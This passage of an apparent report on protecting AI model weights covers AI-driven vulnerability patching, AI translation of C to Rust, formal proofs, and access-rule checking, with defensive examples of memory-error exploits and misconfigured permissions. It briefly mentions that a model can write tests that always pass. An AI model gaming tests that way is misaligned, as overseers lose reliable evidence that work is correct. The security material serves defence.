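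AI can do some of this checking, as Cloudflare's second agent does, though how far a lab can rely on AI reviewers is a separate problem. Good evidence also makes reports easier to act on. Cornelißen's small project checks every finding and sends maintainers a demonstration they can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects.

### Code the lab owns

A lab can change its own code without a volunteer maintainer's approval. Anthropic's Claude Security tool scans customers' code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with the Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The open-source programme had 97 known patches at that point, after months of scanning. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure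 process.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic didn't say how many companies made the 2,100 fixes, how serious the flaws were, or how many other flaws the tool had found. An easy fix in an internal web page would count as much as a hard one in an encryption library. Still, Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single release support the same conclusion, and those were in a large, complicated program with its own paid engineers.

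The companies kept people in the process and got this speed by not having to wait for anyone outside. When Anthropic moved the tool's scans to its stronger Mythos 5 model in August, a person still had to review and approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Premise 3 therefore looks fairly plausible for a lab's own code, because the lab can assign more reviewers, decide which fixes come first and install them when it likes.

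### Can a lab leave the maintainers' queue?

Much of the code a lab runs belongs to other people. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scanned underpin much of its infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. Its dashboard includes flaws in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, and Firecracker, a program that keeps virtual machines apart on a shared computer. A lab that finds a flaw in such software can report it and wait for a fix, patch its own copy, replace the software, or stop using it.

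The quickest of these options is for the lab to patch its own copy. Open-source licences allow this, and a lab following the SL5 draft would already keep its own tested and signed copy of everything that runs in the weight enclave. The lab can report the flaw to the maintainers on the same day, so other users don't lose out. Patching its own copy also lets the lab fix the flaw before attackers can learn about it from a public fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. This makes a slow public release more dangerous for anyone waiting for it.

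Sometimes a project has fixed a flaw in its development version but not in the version people use. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi describes searching for these missing fixes. Such searches used to be very hard and are now easy. Either a lab or an attacker could run one across all the lab's dependencies.

A lab that keeps private patches to a package has to reapply them and check that they still work each time the original project releases a new version. AI can do much of the merging, but a lab with hundreds of altered packages has in effect become the maintainer of all of them, and it lacks the original authors' knowledge of the code. Górny (2026), writing in *The next circle of security hell* as a packager of other people's software, warns that a fix may be invalid or break something else, and that an attempt to solve a project's problem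 can itself become a weakness.

Replacing a dependency makes sense when its maintainers have abandoned it or when the lab uses only a small part of it. A model can write the few functions the lab needs, but the new code won't have been tested by years of use, so the lab would have to audit it from scratch.

Deleting the dependency is better still if the lab can manage without it, because the lab then no longer has to audit, patch or test it. Deletion also fits RAND's advice to shrink the attack surface. AI makes it more practical, since the tracing that shows whether an attacker can reach a piece of code can also show whether the lab's own programs ever use it.

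None of this works for software whose source code the lab doesn't have, which usually includes the built-in software on its chips and many commercial products. For that software, the lab depends on the supplier. Some suppliers have sped up. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. But more patches also mean more changes for the lab to test and install.

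So a lab can avoid the queue for most of the open-source code near its weights if it keeps the amount of that code small, but it could hardly do so for every program it uses.

### Why faster patching has a limit

Quick repairs have become more urgent because attackers now exploit flaws less than a day after disclosure on average, according to figures cited by Aspen Digital. Meanwhile, the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. In response, some security teams aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication.

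Cloudflare thinks the two-hour target for patching is a mistake. If regression testing takes a day, a team can only meet the target by skipping the tests, and the bugs it then lets through tend to be worse than the one it was fixing. Cloudflare learned this partly by letting the model write patches. A few that went out fixed the original flaw but quietly broke something else the code depended on.

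Amdahl's law applies here too. If an AI system writes a patch in 45 minutes, the average in DARPA's contest, and the tests take 24 hours, writing the patch instantly would shorten the total time by only 3%.

The objection matters less for a lab's build-out, though. A day of testing is a long delay when attackers are already using a flaw, but a short one in a programme that lasts years. Many patches can also share one round of tests, much as Mozilla shipped 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox. The number of fixes the lab can review and test each month is what limits the build-out. But when a large batch causes a failure, engineers have to work out which of several hundred changes is responsible. Tests also catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, which may be how Cloudflare's bad patches got out.

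Once the lab is operating, it faces the two-hour problem like everyone else. Cloudflare recommends designing systems so that a single flaw does less damage, by putting defences in front of the program, keeping a flaw in one part from opening up the others, and being able to update every machine at once. Cloudflare sells products of this kind, but the advice is sound. SL5 follows the same logic, since an isolated network and a limit on outgoing data still protect the weights while the lab tests a patch.

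### The outages of November 2026

A week of failures in November 2026 showed how much can depend on routine software changes. On 11 November Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. Two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide halt to US flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment problems on 16 November, and on 17 November Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all reported problems. Many people suspected a cyberattack or AI.

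*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the stated causes were more varied. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing over the summer. It said the outage did not stem from AI, but didn't say what the fix was for. JPMorgan cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that an attack had caused them.

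Officials tied only the NSA's outage to a particular set of security patches. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, and an alert in October had urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected after this patching. The NSA said only that the network had gone down during routine maintenance.

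At a congressional hearing the next day, officials repeatedly named patching as a cause of the outages in general. They didn't say that AI had found the flaws being patched, and Clayton called the incidents unrelated, according to Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. Senator Mark Warner went further, saying the outages appeared to be a consequence of AI finding flaws so fast that everyone had to patch at once. Representative Jim Himes said faster patching could cause more outages but thought the pace was vital. The "consensus" in the headline is therefore mostly among politicians, and the public evidence supports it for one outage.

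That outage is the most relevant to a lab because the NSA's network carries classified communications, so it is more like an isolated network for model weights than an airline's or a bank's systems are. The network went down on 17 November, and three days later people familiar with it said it appeared to be working again (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). A similar failure on a lab's isolated network could stop research there for days. A lab could lower that risk by patching more slowly, but known flaws would then stay open for longer.

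### What an audit cannot show

An audit can't show that a lab's code has no flaws left, even if the lab fixes everything the audit finds. The first of the two Firefox audits led to 22 fixes, but the next model found 271 more flaws within months. The first audit may have covered less of the code, but it probably missed at least some of those flaws in the code it did cover.

Different tools also find different flaws. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that of 18 flaws disclosed in curl in mid-2026, the security company Aisle had found six and Mythos Preview only one. A lab that relied only on its own model would miss flaws that a competitor's or foreign agency's tool could find.

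A lab can use the overlap between two audits to estimate how many flaws both have missed. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

A lab can estimate how many flaws remain in its code by comparing two audits. Suppose one audit finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second audit found half of the first audit's flaws, so it presumably finds about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Together the audits found 80, so about 20 remain. The method assumes that the audits are independent, and two AI models trained on similar data may well miss the same flaws. If both audits missed another 50 flaws for this reason, the estimate would still be 100, and the lab couldn't tell from the audits that it was too low.

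Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, is more hopeful. He argues that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". The number is finite for a fixed piece of code, and a lab needs to find only the flaws its attackers could find. If the attackers are criminals using public models, a lab that audits its code first with a stronger model may find nearly all of those flaws. It can't expect the same against an OC5 attacker, because it can't test its code against methods it has never seen. The code also keeps changing, and every new feature or patch can add flaws.

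A lab can rule out a whole class of flaw only by changing the code so that such flaws cannot occur, or by proving that the code contains none.

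## Rewriting code in memory-safe languages and proving it correct

Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, are the largest class of flaw that a lab could rule out this way. In C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems, drivers and encryption libraries, programmers have to avoid these errors themselves. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Moving a large program to Rust used to cost too much for almost anyone to try, but AI has now done it several times in days or weeks. Mathematical proofs can rule out other kinds of error too, and AI has begun to write such proofs.

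### How a memory error lets an attacker in

Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, explains the problem with a C program much like this one, which checks a password:

```c
int check(const char *typed) {
    char buffer[8];
    int allowed = 0;
    strcpy(buffer, typed);
    if (strcmp(buffer, "open123") == 0)
        allowed = 1;
    return allowed;
}
```

The program reserves eight bytes for `buffer`, and `allowed` may come right after them in memory. `strcpy` copies whatever the user typed without checking that it fits. If the user types nine characters, the ninth lands in `allowed`, which is then no longer zero, and the function accepts a wrong password. Compilers now rearrange variables and add guard values to make this harder, so real attacks take more steps, but they can let the attacker run any code.

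Rust stores each piece of text with its length. If a copy doesn't fit, the program either makes more room for it or crashes, which is a nuisance but much better than a break-in.

Other memory errors are a matter of timing. A C program can hand a block of memory back to the system on one line and use it again on the next:

```c
free(session);
send_reply(session->address);
```

By then the block may contain something the attacker supplied. Rust's ownership rules prevent this. Every value has exactly one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes away. The program can move a value to a new owner, after which the old name no longer works, or lend it out. At any moment, either several parts of the program can read a borrowed value or one part can change it, and no loan can outlast the owner. The compiler checks all this before the program runs, so a Rust version of those two lines wouldn't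 compile.

Code that accesses hardware or calls a C library can't always follow these rules. Programmers put code that can't in a block marked `unsafe`, where they do some of the checks themselves. The amount of unsafe code left after a rewrite is a useful measure of what the rewrite achieved.

### What Rust did for Android

According to figures Wallach cites, roughly 70% of reported flaws in critical software such as Chrome and Windows are memory errors. The share was no lower in Android, Google's phone operating system, in 2019, but it fell below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

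Google has found one potentially exploitable memory flaw in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. One flaw is too few to give a precise rate for Rust, but even at the top of a 95% confidence interval, which is five or six flaws, the C and C++ rate would be around 900 times higher. The Rust code is newer, though, so people have had less time to find flaws in it.

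Rust also eases the shortage of reviewers. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes.

Google got most of this benefit by writing new code in Rust and leaving the old code alone. That works because people keep finding and fixing the flaws in old code, so newer code tends to have more of them. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) describes this as flaws having a half-life. But this approach took Android six years, and an OC5 attacker may well be saving up flaws in the old code that Google left alone. A lab aiming for 2028 would have to replace some of that code directly.

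Hardly anyone has done this for the most important programs. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) counts 120,019 lines of Rust among the 31 million in Linux, or 0.39%. Rebert asks in a slide presentation whether the full transition to memory safety will take until 2060, or until 2035 if AI speeds up work on software by 10 to 100 times.

### How AI translates a program

Older converters such as c2rust turn C into Rust mechanically, but their output is mostly unsafe code, so the program stays about as vulnerable as before. AI can restructure a program to fit Rust's rules. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes how Intel's translation tool, IDEAS, does this.

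The tool first splits the program by finding which functions and data structures use which others. It starts with those that depend on nothing else, and it groups functions that depend on each other in a circle.

A language model then translates one piece at a time. For each piece, ordinary software selects the Rust already written for closely related pieces and examples of how the C program uses the piece, and shows both to the model. The examples matter because C code often doesn't specify what kind of data a block of memory holds, so the model has to infer it from how the program uses that memory.

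Next, the tool compiles the result with a setting that forbids unsafe code. If the piece doesn't compile, the model tries again.

To test a translated piece, the tool wraps it in a thin layer that lets the remaining C code call it. The program, now part C and part Rust, should pass the same tests as the original. If it fails one, the model translates the piece again from scratch.

The wrappers usually need unsafe code, so the tool removes them once everything is in Rust. The program then has no unsafe code, but other C programs can no longer call it.

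*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) splits programs by feature instead. Its system, Reboot, removes features from the C program one at a time until almost nothing is left, translates what remains, and then restores the features in Rust, so it has a complete program to test at every step. For a JavaScript interpreter, the simplest version could just print a piece of text.

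Translating code suits AI unusually well because the original program gives the right answer for almost any input. Engineers can feed random data to both versions and look for differences, a method called differential fuzzing. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using this method when AI helped rewrite giflib, a C library for reading images. The new version ran as fast as the old one, though InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the AI's translations still needed human oversight. A study by He and colleagues found that AI helped much less with old code than with new, but translation may be an exception, at least where the old code has good tests.

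### What translation has achieved

Intel built its tool for TRACTOR, a DARPA programme that began in June 2025 with six teams. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of translating C to Rust automatically, as well as a skilled Rust developer would. Wallach, who manages the programme, said in his 2026 keynote that it was too early to say which team was winning. By August, Intel's tool, using the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, had fully translated 75 of the 80 small projects in the programme's second set of tests. Each project had 150 to 3,000 lines. Another team combines AI with conventional program analysis and is building a tool meant to guarantee that a translation is correct, according to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*.

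Developers have also translated much larger programs. The table includes figures from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) and *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026), alongside the Reboot and Intel results. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, LibJS is the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine, and libgit2 is a library for tracking versions of code.

| Program | From | Size | Time | AI cost | Test results | Unsafe code |
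|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Zig | 535,496 lines | 11 days | $165,000 | Passed its whole test suite; 19 regressions found later | About 4% |
| Part of LibJS | C++ | 25,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | Not given | No regressions in 65,359 tests | Not given |
| Six interpreters | C | 6,000–23,000 lines each | 28–90 hours each | $460–1,780 each | Passed all supplied tests and 62–92% of unseen ones | None |
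| libgit2's command-line example | C | 112,000 lines | Not given | About $2,500 | One command crashed, then matched the original after repairs | None |

The Bun rewrite is the closest thing yet to a lab rewriting its own software. Anthropic owns Bun, and the company's Claude Code application runs on it. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he describes the process in detail. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. Then up to 64 copies of the model worked through all 1,448 files. At least two more copies reviewed each piece of work, seeing only the changed code, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

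Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers a year. He merged the new version on 14 May 2026, and Claude Code first shipped with it on 17 June. Getting the finished translation into a product took about three times as long as making it, but the whole project took under seven weeks.

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and updated a list. Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, so the update ran in the version developers use for testing but not in the released one.

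According to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rapid rewrite takes an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a large budget for AI. A frontier lab has the budget and can probably find the engineer, but the tests are harder to get. Wallach points out that old programs often lack good ones, and that showing two programs to be equivalent is harder than translating one into the other.

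The libgit2 experiment shows what can go wrong without tests, which Arvinte and Cornelius deliberately left out. The Rust version compiled, but one command crashed immediately and several file-handling functions were empty. A person fixed the command in eight hours with $6.50 of help from a model, but the team checked exact behaviour only for that command.

Passing the available tests isn't enough either. The Reboot interpreters passed every test the system had, but failed between 8% and 38% of the tests it hadn't been given. A lab could hardly accept that failure rate in a program that controls who can read its weights. But AI can also write more tests. Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 of the small TRACTOR libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. The tests exercised a median of 91% of the branches in the code, and were as good as expert-written tests for guiding translation. None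 of these projects had more than 3,500 lines, and the team doesn't claim that the method already works for millions of lines.

The price of rewriting code has fallen sharply. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Rewriting Bun cost 31 cents a line in AI fees, though this leaves out Sumner's time, years of earlier work on the tests and 11 rounds of AI security review afterwards. In 2025, Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* proposed securing 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030, which would cost about $31 million at Bun's rate. Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading labs can have up to billions of lines. Each billion would cost about $310 million at Bun's rate and take about 1,900 projects the size of Sumner's. A large lab could afford that, but it wouldn't have tests as good as Bun's for all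 that code.

### What a proof adds

A memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. Formal verification rules this out for any behaviour that somebody can describe exactly in a specification. A proof shows that the program always meets the specification, and a fairly small program called a checker confirms each step of the proof.

Take the limit on how fast data can leave the weight enclave. The specification might require that over any period of t seconds the enclave sends at most this many bytes:

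B + R × t

R is the permitted rate, and B is a small allowance for bursts. The implementation keeps a credit that grows by R every second but never exceeds B. It sends a message of n bytes only if the credit is at least n, and then subtracts n from the credit.

The proof goes as follows. The credit is at most B at the start of any period and grows by at most R × t during it. Every byte sent uses one unit of credit, and the credit never falls below zero. The enclave therefore can't have sent more than B + R × t bytes, whatever messages anyone asked it to send. Tests could try only some of the possible sequences of messages. A proof about real code is much longer, because it also has to deal with rounding, counters that run out of digits and clocks that jump.

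Proofs are especially useful for work done by AI because the checker rejects any proof with a wrong step. People still have to read the specification, but they don't have to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it. For a lab short of reviewers, this could remove much of the obstacle to premise 3, that checking has to keep up with AI's output.

### From seL4 to proofs written by AI

Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for almost everyone. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) of about 8,700 lines of C. A team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed the proof in 2009. It was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, including the tools the team had to develop, compared with about two person-years to design and write the kernel. Each line of code therefore required about 23 lines of proof and half a working day.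 The proof also assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct, although later work dealt with the compiler.

AI is reducing the effort this takes. In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, 44% in Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. Most of the tasks were short exercises, much simpler than verifying an operating system, but the models were several generations older than today's.

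In 2026 Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such proofs, combined rewriting and proving on real code. It rewrote in Rust the part of a Linux camera driver that interprets incoming data, and used differential fuzzing to compare the two versions. It then converted the Rust into Lean to prove that the code handles every possible input safely. The conversion went smoothly, whereas a data type had caused problems in the company's earlier work on Binder, which passes messages between Android programs. Rust's ownership rules also help with the proof, because a proof about C has to consider whether another part of the program might change the same memory at any moment.

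### Proving the right thing

To prove a program correct, somebody first has to write a specification of what it should do, and that can be long. The main specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. A mathematical conjecture usually has a short statement that mathematicians already agree on, so little is left to dispute once the checker accepts a proof.

If the specification is wrong, a correct proof gives false confidence. Suppose engineers meant to limit the data leaving the whole enclave, but wrote a specification that limits each connection separately. The proof would still be valid, but a thief who opened a hundred connections could copy a file in less than a day instead of three months.

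AI can help draft specifications and look for cases they miss. But a lab that lets one model write the program, the specification and the proof has no independent evidence that the specification matches what the lab wants. Arvinte and Cornelius warn of a similar problem in testing, where a model can write tests that always pass.

Some security goals are easy to specify, such as "No program runs without a valid signature" or the limit on outgoing data. "Researchers can do their work but can't steal the model" is much harder to specify, because someone would have to define which of a researcher's ordinary actions count as stealing. Proofs therefore suit the barriers around the weights better than the research done inside them.

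### Which of a lab's systems could change in months

The table gives rough judgements, based on the results so far and on who controls each kind of code.

| Code | Who controls it | Rewrite in a memory-safe language | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that load, decrypt and serve the weights | The lab | Months | Months, for a few key properties |
| Parsers and small network services | Mostly open-source projects | Months | Realistic for the smallest |
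| Linux kernel | An open-source project with many contributors | Years | Unrealistic as a whole |
| Network and storage drivers | Open-source projects and vendors | Months each, if the source is open | Selected parts |
| Accelerator drivers and firmware | Mostly chip vendors | When the vendor does it | When the vendor does it |
| Code that runs on accelerators | The lab and chip vendors | Poor fit for now | Selected routines |
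| Python research code | The lab | Little to gain | Unrealistic |

The programs that handle the weights are the best place to start because the lab owns them, can keep them small and can decide how often they change. At the speeds in the table of translations, AI would need days or weeks to rewrite them. The whole project would take months, most of them spent on testing, review and gradual rollout.

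Parsers come next. They turn incoming data, such as an image or a web request, into a form the program can use, so they are often the first code an attacker can reach. Wallach says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of publicly listed flaws in C and C++ programs. Parsers also have clear inputs and outputs, which makes it easy to compare an old one with a new one. Google's Chromium browser project has already replaced its parsers for web fonts and two common data formats with Rust versions.

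Translating Linux's 31 million lines would cost under $10 million at Bun's rate, but the translation would be out of date before anyone finished testing it. No test suite covers all the hardware Linux runs on, and its developers fix about 13 listed flaws a day. A lab would do better to remove the parts of the kernel it doesn't use. It could also run Linux on top of a small kernel that has been proved correct, such as seL4, which keeps programs apart. A flaw in Linux then wouldn't let an attacker switch off the limit on outgoing data, for example. It might still expose the weights, because the copy of Linux that runs the accelerators (the chips that do the model's calculations) needs access to the weights.

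Developers can rewrite drivers one at a time, and some parts of the Linux project now accept new ones only in Rust. Accelerator drivers are harder to rewrite, because chip makers often keep parts of them closed. A lab that designs its own chips, as Google does, has more control over their drivers. The owner of a closed operating system decides how fast to rewrite it. Microsoft has rewritten small parts of Windows in Rust but has no plan to convert the rest.

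Firmware, the software built into chips and other devices, has the same ownership problem and some others. Arvinte and Cornelius say that any use of assembly code or low-level hardware libraries makes a fully safe translation impossible, and that some devices have no Rust compiler. But Google has used Rust in Android firmware for years, and Vander Stoep thinks it can greatly improve security there because other protections often don't fit.

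The code that runs on accelerators is mostly written in specialised versions of C++ or in languages made for a particular chip. Memory-safe alternatives exist, but they are immature, and engineers keep rewriting this code to make it faster. Python research code may change every day, and translating it would bring little benefit because Python is already memory-safe. However, this research code calls large C++ libraries that aren't memory-safe. A lab could gradually replace the parts of those libraries that read untrusted files while researchers carry on in Python.

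A lab that has the source code of a C program but no time to translate it can recompile the program with Fil-C, a compiler that adds memory checks. Rebert's slides quote developers who say this takes up to four times the processing and three to six times the memory. That might be acceptable for a login service, but hardly for one that runs a frontier model.

### Whether to shrink the code first

RAND's advice to reduce what attackers can target suggests that a lab should delete as much code as it can before rewriting the rest or proving it correct. This makes the most sense for proofs. At seL4's rate, proving a 50,000-line program correct would take about 115 person-years, and cutting it to 5,000 lines would reduce that to about 11. AI makes both figures smaller, but people would still have far less specification to read for the shorter program.

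The argument is weaker for translation. Translating an unneeded line costs a few cents, while checking whether anyone needs it may require a meeting. Removing features also changes what the program does, so testers can no longer rely on the original program's output as the right answer for every test. Sumner copied Bun's structure and left cleanup for later. Intel's team also makes code safe first, because it finds safe code easier to understand and change.

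A lab could use Reboot's method to trim a C program while translating it. Reboot removes features one by one and tests what remains. Wang and colleagues do this only to make translation easier and then restore every feature, but a lab could leave out the ones it doesn't want.

For code that runs in the weight enclave, shrinking it before translating it is probably right, because the lab also has to test, sign and update all of that code. Elsewhere, a lab can translate first and delete unneeded code later, as long as it does delete it.

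### Attacks that still work

Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, finished replacing its basic commands with Rust versions in 2026. An audit found 113 issues in the new code, and 44 of its flaws received public vulnerability numbers. None was a memory error. Several let an attacker swap one file for another after a program had checked it but before the program used it. Another let the command for deleting files bypass the safeguard against deleting the whole system. The developers had introduced errors like these during the rewrite, so a lab that translates its code should audit it again.

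A rewrite in Rust can also turn a security flaw into an outage, because Rust protects data by stopping the program when certain errors occur. Wallach mentions that an error of this kind caused an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025.

Even a fully proven program depends on the hardware it runs on. A fault in a memory chip can make correct code do something else. Replacing every line of C would not stop Spectre or Meltdown, two attacks that use the timing of a processor's operations to work out secrets. It would also leave open most of the other routes on the list Nevo takes from RAND, such as wiretaps, bribes and tampered equipment.

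Stolen credentials may be the most ordinary of the remaining dangers. Even a program with a perfect proof of correctness will give the weights to anyone with a valid key and the right permissions. Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, without needing to exploit a memory error.

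## Configurations, access rules and monitoring

Even perfect code doesn't protect the weights if the system is misconfigured. RAND cites the bank Capital One, where a wrong firewall setting exposed 80,000 customers' account details to an outsider in 2019. Four years later, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of its own confidential data, including passwords, because an access token gave access to more than the company intended. RAND also warns about forgotten copies of the weights, such as files left over from training or a temporary copy that a researcher never deleted.

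AI audits of code tend to miss mistakes in access rules. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) explains that code seldom records what access the organisation wanted to allow. If one user can read another user's records, that is an error only if the organisation didn't want it. A tool can recognise a memory error without knowing what the program is meant to do, because the error can crash the program.

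Excessive permissions are also common. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications built for Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand. It found that 47.7% had permissions they didn't need. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) describes administrators who grant broad access so that nothing breaks, and plan to narrow it later. Frontier labs are presumably more careful, but their engineers have the same temptation.

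### Reviewing one program's access

Amazon's cloud refuses every request by default. It lets a request through if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it.

Suppose a lab has a program called `eval-dashboard`, which draws charts of test results. The program belongs to a group, `research-tools`, and inherits the group's only rule:

```
allow research-tools to read lab-models/*
```

The asterisk matches any text. When an engineer wrote this rule, the store held only test scores and settings. The lab later put its weights in the same store, and nobody looked at the rule again. The dashboard can now read the weights, and so can an attacker who takes over the dashboard.

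An AI model can find this by comparing the dashboard's permissions with its activity. The model collects every rule that applies to the dashboard, including inherited ones, and counts the dashboard's requests in the access log.

| Folder in `lab-models/` | Can the dashboard read it? | Reads in the last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| `scores/` | Yes | 41,200 |
| `settings/` | Yes | 0 |
| `scored-checkpoints/` | Yes | 0 |
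| `weights/` | Yes | 0 |

The folder `scored-checkpoints/` contains old copies of the weights that an evaluation team forgot to delete. The model proposes taking the dashboard out of the group and giving it a rule of its own:

```
allow eval-dashboard to read lab-models/score*
```

The dashboard has to leave the group because a single allowing rule is enough. If it stayed, it would keep all its old access.

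The new rule keeps the dashboard out of `weights/`, but `score*` also matches `scored-checkpoints/`, so the dashboard can still read the old copies. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that should grant access to `project-data/*` grants it to `project-*` instead. A busy reviewer could easily approve either rule.

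### How a checker tests a rule

An automated policy checker can catch this error. Engineers first set two limits: L, the requests that the rule must allow, and U, the most that it may allow. If P is the set of requests the rule does allow, the checker tests whether

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

The rule must allow everything in L and nothing outside U. For the dashboard, L and U are the same and cover only reading files in `scores/`.

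The checker turns the rule and the limits into logical formulas. Its solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that the rule allows but U doesn't. Here the solver could return a request to read `lab-models/scored-checkpoints/run-41`. Given this counterexample, the model changes `score*` to `scores/*`. The solver then shows that the new rule allows no forbidden request, whatever the file's name.

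Without L, a rule that allowed nothing would pass. U is harder to choose. If the engineers had checked only that the dashboard couldn't read `weights/`, the faulty rule would have passed, because the check would have missed the other copies, which they didn't know about. Listing what a program may read is therefore safer than listing what it may not.

Amazon's Zelkova analyses the permission rules of Amazon's cloud in this way. Amazon also developed Cedar, a language for writing permission rules, with a tool that turns them into formulas. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that Cedar's developers have used Lean to verify what its rules mean, but that they test rather than prove that the program enforcing the rules matches this verified version. A checker also covers only the rules that engineers give it, so it can't find a copy of the weights on somebody's laptop.

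### Configurations written by AI

Engineers describe much of a data centre's setup in text files, which specify the machines to start, the networks to connect and the disks to encrypt. Software then builds what the files describe, so a mistake in a file becomes a mistake in the running system. AI models write these files quickly, but the files are not very secure.

Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, had nine models write configuration files for 100 tasks, then ran three security scanners on those files and on 634 written by people. In files of similar size, the AI-written ones had about 3.5 times as many warnings per resource, meaning each machine, disk or other item that a file creates. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource. For files with 20 or more, it was 1.4, which could be due to chance. The larger gap in small files is a problem for reviewers because people tend to approve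 very short files at a glance.

About half the tasks required something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so some of the warnings arose only because the models followed instructions. Excluding those tasks, every model still had at least 2.4 times as many warnings as people did.

More AI-written cloud configurations pass security scans when the prompt lists the security requirements, but how many more depends on the scanner. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write Terraform files for 17 tasks in Amazon's cloud, then checked the files with two scanners, Trivy and the stricter Checkov. When the prompt didn't mention security, hardly any files passed either scanner. When it listed the scanners' requirements in detail, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4's valid files passed Trivy, but only 23.1% passed Checkov.

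Showing a model the scanners' warnings also helped. At first, 18% of GPT-5.4's valid files passed Trivy. After the model revised the files that had warnings, 61% of the valid revisions passed.

Both studies used models older than the best ones labs have now, so the error rates may have fallen. The number of warnings is also a poor measure of how easily someone could steal the weights. In the tests by Vargas and colleagues, the second most common Checkov failure was a storage area with no automatic copy in another region. Such a copy would protect a shop's sales records from a fire, but it would give thieves another place to steal a lab's weights. A lab therefore has to write its own scanner rules. The scanner can then reject any file that breaks them, whether a person or a model wrote it.

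### Access rules written by AI

The newest models still make many mistakes with access rules when they get only one attempt. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 to turn 375 written requirements into Cedar rules. Both models produced valid Cedar more than 97% of the time, but only 34% of GPT-6 Astra's answers and 31% of Claude's passed every check.

Exceptions are one source of error when a model writes access rules. In one requirement, finance managers may issue payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices unless they are on the company network. If the model writes the network exception as a separate rule, managers on the network can also issue payments at night. Similarly, a lab's emergency rule meant only to let engineers into the weight store during an outage could also cancel the requirement for a second person's approval.

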